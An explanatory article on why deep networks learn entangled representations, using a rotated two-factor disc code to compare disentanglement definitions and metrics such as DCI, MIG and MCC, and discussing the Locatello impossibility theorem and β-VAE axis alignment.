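# Entangled representations in deep networks: why they resist interpretation, and what smoothness, monotonic response and robustness would add

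## Representations, units and generative factors

A deep neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list from it. To compute each new number, the simplest kind of layer takes a weighted sum of the old numbers, adds a constant, and applies a simple fixed function to the result, often one that replaces negative values with zero. A training algorithm sets the weights by running the network on many examples, measuring the error in its outputs, and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers in the intermediate layers should represent, and they may not represent anything a person could name.

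The list of numbers a layer outputs is the network's representation, or code, of the input at that layer. In symbols, h = f(x), where x is the input, f is everything the network computes up to that layer, and h is the resulting vector. A code of k numbers is a point in a k-dimensional space, called the latent space. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) define a hidden layer's latent space as the space whose axes are the activation values of the layer's neurons.

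A unit is one coordinate of the code, such as one neuron. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the word more broadly, for any single-number function of the input that can have a meaning of its own. This includes directions in latent space, which are weighted sums of neurons, and the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a code as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Both can also be treated as coordinates, because a sparse autoencoder's features are the coordinates of its own code, and a direction becomes a coordinate if we rotate the axes so that one lies along it.

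### How a network comes to have a representation

An autoencoder is a network with two halves. The encoder f computes a code h from the input x, and the decoder d computes an approximate copy of x from h. Training minimises the reconstruction error, usually the average of ‖x − d(f(x))‖² over the training examples. If h has far fewer numbers than x, the encoder must keep the information needed for reconstruction and can drop the rest. The error depends on the copy, which the decoder computes from all the coordinates of h together, so no term in the error favours coordinates that are meaningful individually.

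Training compares only a classifier's final label with the correct one, so the hidden layers learn whatever codes help produce the correct label. Rudin and colleagues describe a desirable case, in which a network labels a photograph "bedroom" because its lamp unit and its bed unit are both active. They contrast this with a neuron from a standard image network that responds strongly to both dining tables and Greek-style buildings.

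The two kinds of training differ in what information a network can discard. A classifier that sorts discs into large and small can discard their brightness, but an autoencoder that did so would reconstruct the discs less accurately. This makes autoencoders better suited to studying mixing, because when the code retains all the information, any difficulty in reading it comes from how that information is arranged.

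### Generative factors

The coordinates of a readable code are usually expected to correspond to the input's generative factors. These are a handful of underlying properties s₁, s₂, … that are assumed to determine the input together through some process g, so that x = g(s). Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, suggest thinking of g as the rendering of a three-dimensional scene into an image, and of the ideal encoder as a function that undoes g. Applying an encoder f to x gives h = f(g(s)), a function from factors to code, and whether units are mixed depends on this combined function.

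The factors are already mixed in the raw input. *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models* (Whitney, 2016) gives the example of a video in which someone flips a room's light switch, changing every pixel even though only one fact about the room has changed. Faces are harder because identity and expression affect the same pixels. *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling* (2012) points out that identity may well dominate the pixel values even when a task requires only expression.

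In synthetic images the factors are known exactly, because whoever wrote the rendering program chose them. For other data, the list of factors is partly a matter of choice. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) gives the example of an electrical circuit described by temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Resistance depends on temperature, and voltage is current times resistance, so the four quantities have only two degrees of freedom, and temperature and current alone describe the circuit equally well. "One unit per factor" therefore has a definite meaning only once the list is fixed. Nobody has a complete list for photographs or text, and researchers speak instead of features, the properties that the network represents, which may not match anything on a person's list.

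### Two senses of reading a code

Whitney calls a representation interpretable if a person can predict how changing the source will change the code, and how changing the code will change the source. For a single unit, this means a person can tell from the unit's value what is true of the input and, separately, can predict what changing the unit will do.

Oikarinen and colleagues ask that a description of a unit cover the inputs that activate it and exclude those that do not. They imagine a neuron that fires for pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The description "animal" is too broad because it also fits the bear, monkey and flamingo, while "dog" is too narrow because it misses the cat.

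Testing the second ability requires intervening on the representation. In an autoencoder, this means changing one coordinate, running the decoder and looking at the picture, and in a language model it means overwriting a neuron's value during the computation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) describes such a test for a neuron that supposedly represents years. The model gets a prompt asking for the year after 2023, while the neuron is set to the value it takes when the prompt mentions 2000. If the neuron does represent the year, the model should answer 2001.

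Huang and colleagues applied both kinds of test to descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons of GPT-2 XL, an early language model. They sampled 300 neurons from those with the best-scoring descriptions. On average, 64% of the inputs that fitted a description activated the neuron, and the descriptions covered half of the inputs that did activate it. The descriptions did worse in the intervention tests, where neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect on most tasks as neurons chosen at random. This was partly due to the descriptions themselves, since neurons chosen because their activity tracked the concept had much larger effects. Those effects still required hundreds of neurons together, and Huang and colleagues found no task on which a single neuron was enough.

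Even a unit that passes both tests can respond to one concept and promote another. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 215 sparse-autoencoder features from Google's Gemma 2, each with well-supported accounts of what activates it and what amplifying it promotes. In 70.7% of cases, the two concepts differed. Most of these pairs were related. For example, one feature responds to tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. In about 7% of all cases they found no connection, as with a feature that responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst". The exact percentages depend on how finely one divides concepts, which Liu and colleagues judged with a language model's help, but what activates a unit is still a poor guide to what the unit does.

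### The disc, encoded twice

A minimal example with two factors is a picture of a single disc at the centre of a black background. The disc's size s₁ and brightness s₂ vary independently, each on a scale from −1 to 1, and even the dimmest disc is a visible grey. At 64 by 64 pixels, the picture consists of 4,096 numbers, but the two numbers s₁ and s₂ determine all of them.

Take an encoder with two units. In the aligned code, each unit equals one factor: h₁ = s₁ and h₂ = s₂. The rotated code describes the same points after a turn of the axes by 20 degrees. Since the cosine of 20 degrees is about 0.94 and the sine about 0.34, its units are

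h₁′ = 0.94 s₁ + 0.34 s₂

h₂′ = −0.34 s₁ + 0.94 s₂

Here are three quite different discs in both codes:

| Disc | Size s₁ | Brightness s₂ | Aligned code (h₁, h₂) | Rotated code (h₁′, h₂′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly large, medium brightness | 0.50 | 0.00 | (0.50, 0.00) | (0.47, −0.17) |
| Medium-sized, brightest | 0.14 | 1.00 | (0.14, 1.00) | (0.47, 0.89) |
| Very large, dimmest | 0.86 | −1.00 | (0.86, −1.00) | (0.47, −1.23) |

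The rotated code loses no information, because each disc still has its own pair of numbers. Reversing the rotation recovers size as 0.94 h₁′ − 0.34 h₂′ and brightness as 0.34 h₁′ + 0.94 h₂′. A decoder for the aligned code produces identical pictures from the rotated code if it first reverses the rotation.

*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives the general argument for linear autoencoders, whose encoder and decoder only take weighted sums. Rotating the code leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Linear probes, which are weighted sums of all the units, can also predict a property equally well after the rotation, because every probe on the old code has a counterpart on the new code that makes the same predictions. For example, the size probe has weights (1, 0) on the aligned code and (0.94, −0.34) on the rotated code.

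In the aligned code, the first unit alone gives the disc's size. A value of 0.47 means a size of 0.47, whatever the brightness. In the rotated code, the first unit is 0.47 for all three discs in the table, but their sizes run from 0.14 to 0.86, more than a third of the scale. The second unit is just as ambiguous about brightness. A single rotated unit doesn't control a single factor either. Raising the first unit by 0.5 while holding the second fixed makes the decoded disc 0.47 larger and also 0.17 brighter. Enlarging the disc without brightening it requires raising the first unit and lowering the second in the right proportion.

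This is a nuisance in a picture of a disc, but it can be a more serious problem for a robot. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left without moving the knife beside it. If one unit mixes the two positions, a correction meant for the cup can also move the knife. The robot's representation may be complete and predict the scene perfectly, yet no single unit controls the cup alone.

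After a 20-degree rotation, the first unit still follows size so closely that a person who looked at a few dozen discs would probably label it "size" and notice the error only with very bright or very dim ones. At 45 degrees, the label would fit both units equally well. With many factors, a typical rotation puts some of every factor into every unit. Joshi and colleagues call such an encoder linearly entangled. It keeps all the information about the factors but spreads it across the coordinates. Anyone who knows the rotation can undo it, but finding it for the discs requires knowing their true sizes and brightnesses, and the corresponding factor values for a real network are usually unknown.

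Rotated codes are a realistic concern. Klindt and colleagues analysed LeJEPA, a recent method that trains an encoder to give related views of a scene similar codes. They proved that, in an idealised world whose factors are independent and normally distributed, the best possible code equals the true factors up to a rotation, and all rotations score equally well. Gupte and colleagues observed something similar in practice. They repeatedly trained a small language model, Pythia-160M, on its own output, refitting a sparse autoencoder each time. After refitting, the performance of probes that used all the features recovered, but probes restricted to the best few still performed worse than in a comparison model trained on human-written text, which shows that the information remained but was less concentrated.

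### An old hope and two questions

The hope of giving each factor its own unit is more than thirty years old. Schmidhuber (1992), in *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization*, paired every unit with a small network that predicts its value from all the other units, and trained the units to be as hard to predict as possible. The method could include an autoencoder to keep the input recoverable. If several objects moved independently, a different part of the code should represent the position of each. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, made separating factors a general aim for the field. They recommended disentangling as many factors as possible while discarding as little information as practical, because researchers rarely know in advance which factors a later task will need. They also conceded that nobody had a clear way to turn this aim into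 a training objective.

Whitney points out that the most independent factor behind stock prices might be a blend of public opinion, consumer confidence and guesses about the central bank. A unit that captured exactly this blend would be perfectly separated from the others, but most people would find three units with familiar names easier to understand.

One question is why ordinary training produces mixed units when a code with one factor per unit would often serve the task equally well. The other is which properties a code needs before a person can read it, and whether smoothness, a monotonic response to one factor and robustness to small disturbances would be enough.

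## What it means for a representation to be entangled, and how it is measured

Each unit of the rotated disc code changes when the disc's size or brightness changes. A unit responds to a factor if changing only that factor changes the unit's value for at least some inputs. A representation is entangled if some of its units respond to two or more factors, and disentangled if each unit, or each small group of units, responds to only one.

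The condition that the other factors stay the same matters when factors correlate. If larger discs also tend to be brighter, a unit that always equals size correlates with brightness, even though changing brightness alone doesn't affect it. Łazęcka and Szczurek (2026), in *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning*, calculated how strongly each unit can correlate with its own property when such correlations are restricted, allowing any invertible linear recombination of the units. Take two properties that correlate at 0.8 and a code that contains both in full. By their formulas, each unit can match its property perfectly if the units may correlate with each other. The best correlation drops to about 0.89 if the units must be uncorrelated, and to 0.6 if each unit may correlate only with its own property. They proved that this ordering holds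 in general. Statistical independence between units is therefore a poor definition of disentanglement when the factors are dependent.

Entanglement is defined relative to a list of factors, so even a unit that is easy to interpret can count as entangled. In the circuit described by Joshi and colleagues, a unit that tracks voltage is entangled if the listed factors are temperature and current, even though any electrician could interpret it.

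Reordering the units of a disentangled code, rescaling them, or applying an invertible nonlinear function to each one leaves the code disentangled. For example, a unit could equal the cube of the size instead of the size. A general linear mixture of the units, such as the 20-degree rotation, entangles the code.

### Four terms that are easy to confuse with entanglement

A code is distributed if several units together carry one factor. If θ is the direction in which an object faces, the pair (sin θ, cos θ) is a distributed code, since either number alone usually leaves two possible directions. It is not entangled, because both units respond only to direction. If a network's only unit measures the total light coming from a disc, its code is entangled, because the unit responds to both the disc's size and its brightness, but it is not distributed.

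Zhang, Carvalho and Freitas (2025), in *Bridging Compositional and Distributional Semantics*, describe polysemanticity as individual neurons or dimensions encoding multiple unrelated features. The total-light unit is entangled but not polysemantic, because it has one meaning. A unit can also be polysemantic without being entangled. Suppose each picture shows a dining table, a Greek temple or neither, so that the only factor is the kind of object. One unit is 1 for both tables and temples, and a second is 1 for tables and −1 for temples. The first unit has two unrelated meanings, but it isn't entangled because there is no second factor for it to mix with the first.

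Superposition means storing more features than there are units, along directions that are not all at right angles. For example, two units can store three kinds of object along directions 120 degrees apart. If the kind of object is again the only factor, this is superposition without entanglement. The rotated disc code is entangled, but it does not use superposition because it stores two features in two units, along directions at right angles.

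A representation is fractured if several disconnected mechanisms compute a single concept. For example, a network might find the size of small discs by counting bright pixels along a row, and the size of large discs by a separate calculation along a column. Both results feed one unit, whose value always equals the disc's size. The code is then perfectly aligned with the factors, and the fracture is entirely in how the network computes the size.

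| Example | Entangled | Distributed | Polysemantic | Superposition | Fractured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit for total light | yes | no | no | no | no |
| sin θ and cos θ for direction | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Table and temple in two units | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Three kinds of object in two units | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Size from two separate calculations | no | no | no | no | yes |

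The table has no row with superposition alone because storing more features than units forces some features to share a unit. That unit is polysemantic unless the features are related, as three hues on a colour circle would be. The table also has no row with polysemanticity alone, because without superposition the directions of any two features are at right angles. Two features that share a unit can only be at right angles if they also share another unit, which makes the code distributed.

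### Modularity, compactness and explicitness

Two papers independently split disentanglement into nearly the same three parts. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, call them modularity, compactness and explicitness. A code is modular if each unit carries information about at most one factor, compact if each factor sits in one unit or only a few, and explicit if a simple calculation, such as a weighted sum, recovers each factor from the code. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, call them disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Their "disentanglement" is only one of the three parts, so a disentanglement score quoted in a paper may not cover the other two.

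Modularity is the absence of entanglement as defined above, at the level of single units. The rotated disc code is neither modular nor compact, since each factor affects both units. A linear code that has as many units as factors and loses no information is modular exactly when it is compact. Its weights form a square table, with a row for each unit and a column for each factor. Every row has at least one non-zero entry, so if one row has two, there are more non-zero entries than columns, and some column must have two as well. The same argument works with rows and columns swapped. One property can hold without the other only when the number of units differs from the number of factors, the code loses information or the mixing is nonlinear.

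The code (sin θ, cos θ) is modular but not fully compact. Ridgeway and Mozer use it to argue that compactness should not be part of the definition. A single number for direction would be more compact, but 359 degrees and 1 degree would get very different codes although the objects look almost the same. They add that forcing a network into a minimal code can leave training stuck in poor solutions. Eastwood and Williams keep compactness as a criterion, but their own experiment supports the objection. They trained several models on pictures of a teapot that varied in colour and viewing angle. Even InfoGAN, the model with the best completeness score, used three units for the angle around the teapot, and some units in the learned codes looked like sines and cosines of that angle. Compactness still helps a person reading the code, because one number is easier to read than two.

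Explicitness depends on what counts as a simple calculation. Ridgeway and Mozer describe an informal ranking in which a threshold on one unit is simpler than a threshold on a weighted sum of all units, which is simpler than a combination of several thresholds. The rotated disc code is fully explicit by the usual standard, because a weighted sum recovers each factor exactly. An opposite case is a code that represents four kinds of disc on a single unit: small and dim at 0, small and bright at 1, large and dim at 2, and large and bright at 3. This code loses no information and is perfectly compact. One threshold at 1.5 separates large from small, but separating bright from dim takes three thresholds.

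Improving one part of disentanglement can damage another. Ridgeway and Mozer tested the β-VAE, an autoencoder whose penalty, weighted by β, pushes its codes towards a distribution with independent coordinates. On pictures of video game characters, a larger β made the codes more modular but less explicit.

### A definition that uses subspaces instead of axes

Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, start from changes to the world instead of a list of factors. Their example is a grid on which one object can move horizontally or vertically, or change colour. An object that leaves the grid on one side reappears on the opposite side, and the colours also form a circle. Together, these changes form a group, meaning that any two combine into another change in the group and each has one that undoes it. The group G splits into three subgroups,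 G = Gₓ × G_y × G_c, one for each kind of change.

Let w be a state of the world and f(w) its code. The definition has three conditions:

- Every change g of the world has a corresponding change of the code.
- The two correspond exactly: f(g·w) = g·f(w), so changing the world and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it and then changing the code.
- The latent space splits into subspaces, one for each subgroup, such that each subgroup changes the code only within its own subspace.

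For a grid with N positions in each direction and N colours, Higgins and colleagues give a code of six numbers, a cosine and a sine each for horizontal position, vertical position and colour. The horizontal position x becomes (cos 2πx/N, sin 2πx/N). Moving one step to the right rotates this pair by a fixed angle and leaves the other four numbers unchanged. A matrix can carry out each change in position or colour, so they call the code linearly disentangled, which is stricter than the basic definition requires.

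The definition settles the dispute about compactness, since a subspace can have as many dimensions as its subgroup needs. It also rules out some separations that sound reasonable, such as separate units for an object's rotation about the x, y and z axes. Turning an object by 90 degrees about x and then about y gives a different result from turning it in the opposite order, so the group of rotations does not split into three independent parts. A disentangled code needs one subspace for all rotations, though it can still separate rotation from colour.

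Choosing a list of factors is still difficult because a group can split in more than one way. Horizontal and vertical movement can count as two subgroups or as a single one for position, and some splits mix position with colour. Higgins and colleagues assume that the world has a natural split and leave finding it to later work, suggesting that a system could discover it by acting on its surroundings.

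The subspaces need not line up with the units, which matters more for reading a code. In the rotated disc code, enlarging the disc moves the code along (0.94, −0.34) and brightening it moves the code along (0.34, 0.94), except at the ends of the size and brightness scales, where the disc cannot change further. These directions define two separate subspaces, so the rotated code is disentangled by the symmetry-based definition even though neither unit is modular. Higgins and colleagues say their definition agrees with the older demand for modularity, but it does so only for whole subspaces. Modular subspaces are enough for a later layer of the network, but a person looking at one unit at a time needs them to line up with the units.

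### Scoring the disc code

The common scores compare a code with the true values of the factors, so they need data for which someone knows those values.

Eastwood and Williams's score, usually called DCI after their three criteria, begins by training a regressor to predict each factor from the whole code. The regressor supplies an importance R_ij for unit i in predicting factor j. Dividing by the unit's total importance gives shares that add up to one,

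P_ij = R_ij / Σ_k R_ik,

and the disentanglement score of unit i is

D_i = 1 − H(P_i), where H(P_i) = −Σ_j P_ij log_K P_ij

and K is the number of factors. The entropy H is 0 if all the importance goes to one factor and 1 if it is spread evenly. The overall score is the average of the D_i, weighted by each unit's share of the total importance, so unused units do not count. Completeness uses the same calculation with units and factors exchanged, and informativeness is the regressor's prediction error.

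For the rotated disc code, the best linear regressor reverses the rotation. Eastwood and Williams use the absolute weights of a linear regressor as the importances, so the first unit has importance 0.94 for size and 0.34 for brightness, which become shares of 0.73 and 0.27. The entropy is 0.84 bits and the score is about 0.16, which is low for a unit that most people would label "size". The second unit gets the same score, so the overall score is also 0.16. Even a rotation of five degrees lowers the score to 0.60.

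Squaring the weights is just as defensible, because with independent factors the squares give each factor's share of the unit's variance. The shares are then 0.88 and 0.12, and the score rises to about 0.48 for the same code. Eastwood and Williams's results similarly depend on the choice of regressor. A code from principal component analysis scored 0.29 with a sparse linear regressor and 0.50 with a random forest, which measures importance by counting how often its decision trees split on a unit. An ordinary variational autoencoder narrowly beat the β-VAE with the linear regressor but lost to it with the random forest.

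They also point out that the disentanglement score is meaningless when the data determine the factors only up to a rotation, because the score then depends on an arbitrary choice of rotation. This is the case in the idealised world of Klindt and colleagues.

The mutual information gap, or MIG, avoids the regressor. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, use the mutual information I(h_i; s_j), the number of bits that a unit's value gives about a factor. For each factor they take the two most informative units and measure the gap between them:

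MIG = (1/K) Σ_j [I(h_a; s_j) − I(h_b; s_j)] / H(s_j)

Here h_a is the unit with the most information about s_j, and h_b is the unit with the second most. Dividing by H(s_j), the entropy of the factor, keeps the result between 0 and 1. Rotation narrows the gap because it spreads information about each factor over several units.

The formula needs factors with a finite number of levels. If all sizes and brightnesses are equally likely and we divide each scale into 16 equal steps, each factor has an entropy of 4 bits. The two rotated units carry about 1.60 and 0.25 bits about size, so MIG is 0.34. With four steps, MIG is 0.51.

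The gap is larger for more compact codes, so (sin θ, cos θ) gets a MIG of zero if all directions are equally likely, because both units are equally informative. MIG can also miss a failure of modularity, because it compares units for the same factor but not factors within the same unit. In experiments on sequence data, *FAVAE* (2019) found that MIG could become large when one unit held all the factors, and excluded those cases. A variational autoencoder gives each unit a mean and a spread, and *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) found lower MIG values for codes sampled with that spread than for the means alone.

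The mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, is the standard score in research on identifiability, which studies when data and assumptions determine the true factors. *ICE-BeeM* (2020) sets out the steps: calculate the correlation between every factor and every unit, pair them one to one so that the total is as large as possible, and average. In symbols,

MCC = (1/d) max_π Σ_j |corr(s_j, h_π(j))|,

where d is the number of factors and π runs over all pairings. *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (2026) still uses the same formula. For the rotated disc code, each factor correlates at 0.94 with its best unit, so MCC is 0.94. Even at 45 degrees, where both units are equal mixtures, it is 0.71.

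Rescaling a unit does not change its correlation with a factor, but transforming it nonlinearly does. *Continual Learning of Nonlinear Independent Representations* (2024) gives the extreme example of a squared relation, for which the correlation can be zero, and uses a small network to make the relation between each unit and factor linear before measuring it. A milder case is a code with units s₁³ and s₂³, which separates the two factors completely but has an MCC of only 0.92, lower than that of the rotated code. Correlating ranks instead of values would raise the cubed code's MCC to 1.

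Researchers often also report R², the share of the factors' variance that a prediction from all the units accounts for. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) uses MCC to test whether single factors are recovered and R² to test whether a subspace is. With linear predictions, R² is the same whether the units align perfectly with the factors or are a rotation of them.

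The table compares the rotated code with the cubed one, assuming all sizes and brightnesses are equally likely. It includes Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score, which for two factors is 1 minus the squared ratio of the smaller to the larger mutual information.

| Score | Rotated code | Cubed code |
|---|---|---|
| R², linear prediction | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Modularity score | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| MCC | 0.94 | 0.92 |
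| DCI disentanglement, squared weights | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| MIG, 16 steps | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| DCI disentanglement, absolute weights | 0.16 | 1.00 |

A score of 0.9 therefore has no fixed meaning across metrics, and this holds for trained networks too. In *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning*, Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2026) scored autoencoders whose decoders build a picture by gradually removing noise. Three versions, each trained ten times on synthetic pictures of simple objects, averaged between 0.83 and 0.93 on DCI disentanglement but only between 0.22 and 0.40 on MIG.

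### When the scores mislead

Differences in scale would be tolerable if each score ranked codes correctly. To test whether they do, Joshi and colleagues constructed codes from formulas instead of training networks, usually with five factors and 1,000 samples, so they knew in advance how mixed each code was. They call a metric misspecified when the factors or the encoder violate one of its assumptions. The resulting error is systematic, so more data does not remove it.

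In their review of 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 on causal representation learning and related methods, MCC appeared in 25 papers, R² in nine and DCI in two.

Correlated factors inflate MCC. In one example, two units are identical, each equal to the sum of two factors, so the factors cannot be recovered from them. If the factors correlate at ρ, each unit's correlation with either factor is √((1 + ρ)/2). This is 0.71 for independent factors but 0.97 for ρ = 0.9, a score that most papers would present as a success. The DCI disentanglement score can instead be too low. It falls close to zero for moderately mixed codes, so it barely distinguishes them from useless ones. R² was unaffected by correlation between factors, but it does not test whether individual units correspond to individual factors.

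MCC can fail to detect missing factors because it averages only over the pairs it has matched. In these tests, a code that kept only one factor out of ten still scored 1.0, while R² fell in proportion to the number of factors lost. The paper contradicts itself on DCI. It proves that the disentanglement score stays at 1 when factors are missing, but describes the score as declining steadily in an experiment. This may be because tree-based regressors often scale their importances to add up to one for every factor, including those they cannot predict, whereas the proof assumes that the importances for such factors are all zero.

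A code can omit a factor without losing information if that factor can be computed from the others. R² accounted for this when one factor was the cube of another. But when a factor depended on two others jointly, as voltage depends on current and resistance, every metric gave the code a lower score even though it had lost no information.

Surplus units can make scores too low or too high. With a sine and a cosine for every factor, MCC was about 0.85, and it fell to about 0.65 when ten units shared each factor, although the factors remained fully recoverable. DCI disentanglement correctly stayed near 1 for these codes. But for linearly mixed codes it rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 units per factor to about 0.80 with ten, so adding mixed units made the code look more disentangled. This matters for sparse autoencoders, which have far more units than there are known factors.

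Noise can get a high MCC when the sample is small. MCC uses the best match for each factor, and among many random units some will correlate with it by chance. For m units and n samples, Joshi and colleagues derive a lower bound of roughly √(2 log m / n) on the score of a random code. With half as many units as samples, they observed an MCC of 0.83 for noise. They advise against trusting MCC when there is more than one unit for every ten samples, and warn that studies of language models routinely exceed this limit, with thousands of units and a few hundred samples.

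That rule is probably too strict for large models. The bounds they list beside the observed scores fit a code of ten units, for which the score of 0.83 would come from only 20 samples. The bound grows with the logarithm of the number of units, so for 4,096 units and 500 samples it is only about 0.18, even though the units outnumber the samples eight to one. They also recommend scoring a random code with the same number of units and samples and reporting the result next to the real code's score, which avoids relying on the rule.

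Joshi and colleagues consider MCC, DCI disentanglement and R² all reliable when the factors are independent and there are as many units as factors. The disc code meets both conditions, yet its scores range from 0.16 to 1.00. Joshi and colleagues measure mixing by the condition number of the mixing matrix, which is the ratio between the most and the least it stretches any direction, and they treat a value of 1 as no mixing. Every pure rotation has a condition number of 1, so this measure would not detect the 45-degree rotation that leaves both disc units equally ambiguous.

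## Why training does not assign one factor to each unit

Many training objectives give the same value to a code and to every rotation of it, so nothing steers training towards the rotation whose units match the factors. The simplest example has two independent factors that both follow the standard normal, or Gaussian, distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2)

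Suppose two factors, s₁ and s₂, are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. Their joint density depends only on s₁² + s₂², the squared distance from the origin, which a rotation leaves unchanged. If two units encode the factors rotated by any angle, the units are therefore also independent and standard normal, so no statistic of the codes can show whether the units match the factors.

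As with the disc decoder, the next layer can undo the rotation at no cost. If it multiplies the code h by a weight matrix W, and R is the rotation, whose transpose Rᵀ reverses it, then

Wh = (WRᵀ)(Rh)

Replacing h with Rh and W with WRᵀ therefore does not change the training error. Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of the squared weights, stays the same too, because rotating the rows of W does not change their lengths.

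The discs are less symmetric. If all sizes and brightnesses are equally likely, the aligned codes fill a square, and a rotation tilts it. After the rotation, the units are no longer independent, since one unit can reach its maximum only at a particular value of the other. Independent component analysis (ICA) recovers factors from a linear mixture by searching for units that are independent of each other. It succeeds if the factors are independent and at most one is Gaussian.

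A deep network can also mix factors nonlinearly, and then their independence is not enough to identify them, even up to harmless changes such as reordering and rescaling. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) recounts a 1999 result by Hyvärinen and Pajunen that infinitely many nonlinear solutions have independent components.

### An impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a version of this result for disentanglement. The theorem has three premises:

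- There are at least two factors.
- The factors are independent, so their joint density is the product of their separate densities.
- The learner sees only the inputs x, without labels, and makes no assumption about the process g that produces them.

Under these premises, infinitely many invertible functions f turn the factors s into new variables ŝ = f(s) with the same distribution as s. At almost every point, changing any one factor changes all of the new variables.

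The inputs then have two equally good explanations, because applying g to s gives the same distribution as starting from ŝ, undoing f and then applying g. A code with one unit for each factor in s is completely entangled with respect to ŝ, and the data cannot show which set of factors is the true one.

Locatello and colleagues prove the theorem by constructing f in four steps:

1. Replace each factor by the share of cases that lie below its value. The result is evenly spread between 0 and 1.
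2. Stretch each of these numbers so that it follows the standard normal distribution.
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix, such as a rotation, that has no zero entries. The results are still independent and standard normal, but each now depends on every factor.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, which restores the original distributions.

Any orthogonal matrix without zeros works, so there are infinitely many such functions. For the discs, suppose step 3 uses the 20-degree rotation. A disc with size 0.50 and brightness 0 gets the new values 0.47 and −0.18. Raising only the brightness to 0.90 changes them to 0.77 and 0.81, so the first new variable depends on brightness as well as size. Yet across all discs, both new variables are evenly spread from −1 to 1 and independent of each other, just as size and brightness are. They therefore fill the same square, whereas an ordinary rotation would tilt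 it.

*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the result holds even with infinitely many examples, so more data would not help. But the theorem covers arbitrary processes g, and real processes may have structure that narrows the choice. For example, drawing a disc from its size and brightness takes a few lines of code, while drawing it from the two new variables requires undoing f first. A method that favoured simple processes could therefore pick the right explanation. Locatello and colleagues call such a preference an inductive bias, and they conclude that success needs both a method with such a bias and data that suit it. Their proof covers only independent factors, although they expect a similar result for dependent ones. It does not apply if the learner has labels.

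### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues tested existing methods by training six variants of the variational autoencoder on seven image data sets with known factors. They trained each variant at six strengths of its penalty and with 50 random seeds, which set the initial weights and other chance elements of training. The more than 12,000 resulting models all had the same basic architecture and ten units in the code.

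On average, the choice of method accounted for 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together accounted for 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. In many cases a good run with a badly chosen penalty strength scored higher than a bad run with a well-chosen one.

Without known factors, people have to identify the good runs from quantities such as the reconstruction error, and none of those Locatello and colleagues tried tracked disentanglement reliably. They also tested whether good settings carry over. When only the seed changed, the settings with the best score for one seed did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 80.7% of trials. The figure fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9%, little better than chance, when the disentanglement metric changed too.

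Most of the methods try to make the units independent, and they largely succeeded for the sampled codes, which include random noise. But the units' means, which researchers usually treat as the code, generally became more dependent on each other as the penalty grew.

The seed's large effect would be expected if the objectives barely distinguished between axes, although some runs may simply have got stuck in poor solutions. Results still vary between runs, so Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, recommend training a variational autoencoder several times and matching units across runs before interpreting them.

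### Why the β-VAE favours some axes

Even so, the β-VAE tends to align its units with factors better than a plain autoencoder does. Like any variational autoencoder, it gives each unit j a mean μ_j and a variance σ_j², and the decoder reconstructs the input from values drawn at random from the normal distributions they define. The loss for one input is

reconstruction error + (β/2) Σ_j (μ_j² + σ_j² − log σ_j² − 1)

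The sum is smallest when every unit has mean 0 and variance 1, and the code then carries no information about the input. A larger β therefore penalizes the code more heavily for carrying information. With β = 1, the model is an ordinary variational autoencoder.

Nothing in this description obviously favours particular axes. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, proved that the idealised objective does not change if one rotates the encoder's output and lets the decoder reverse the rotation. They traced the alignment to an implementation detail, which is that the encoder outputs a separate variance for each unit but no correlations between units, so the noise has to line up with the axes. Designers probably chose this diagonal form for convenience, hence the "by accident" in the title.

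The effect depends on how training distributes precision. The −log σ_j² terms make low noise expensive, so the network cannot make every unit precise. A little noise in unit j shifts the reconstruction along a direction c_j, which describes how the picture changes as that unit increases. The average error from the noise is approximately

Σ_j σ_j² ‖c_j‖²

It helps to give units with a large effect on the picture less noise than the others. The benefit is greatest when the units' effects are as unequal as possible.

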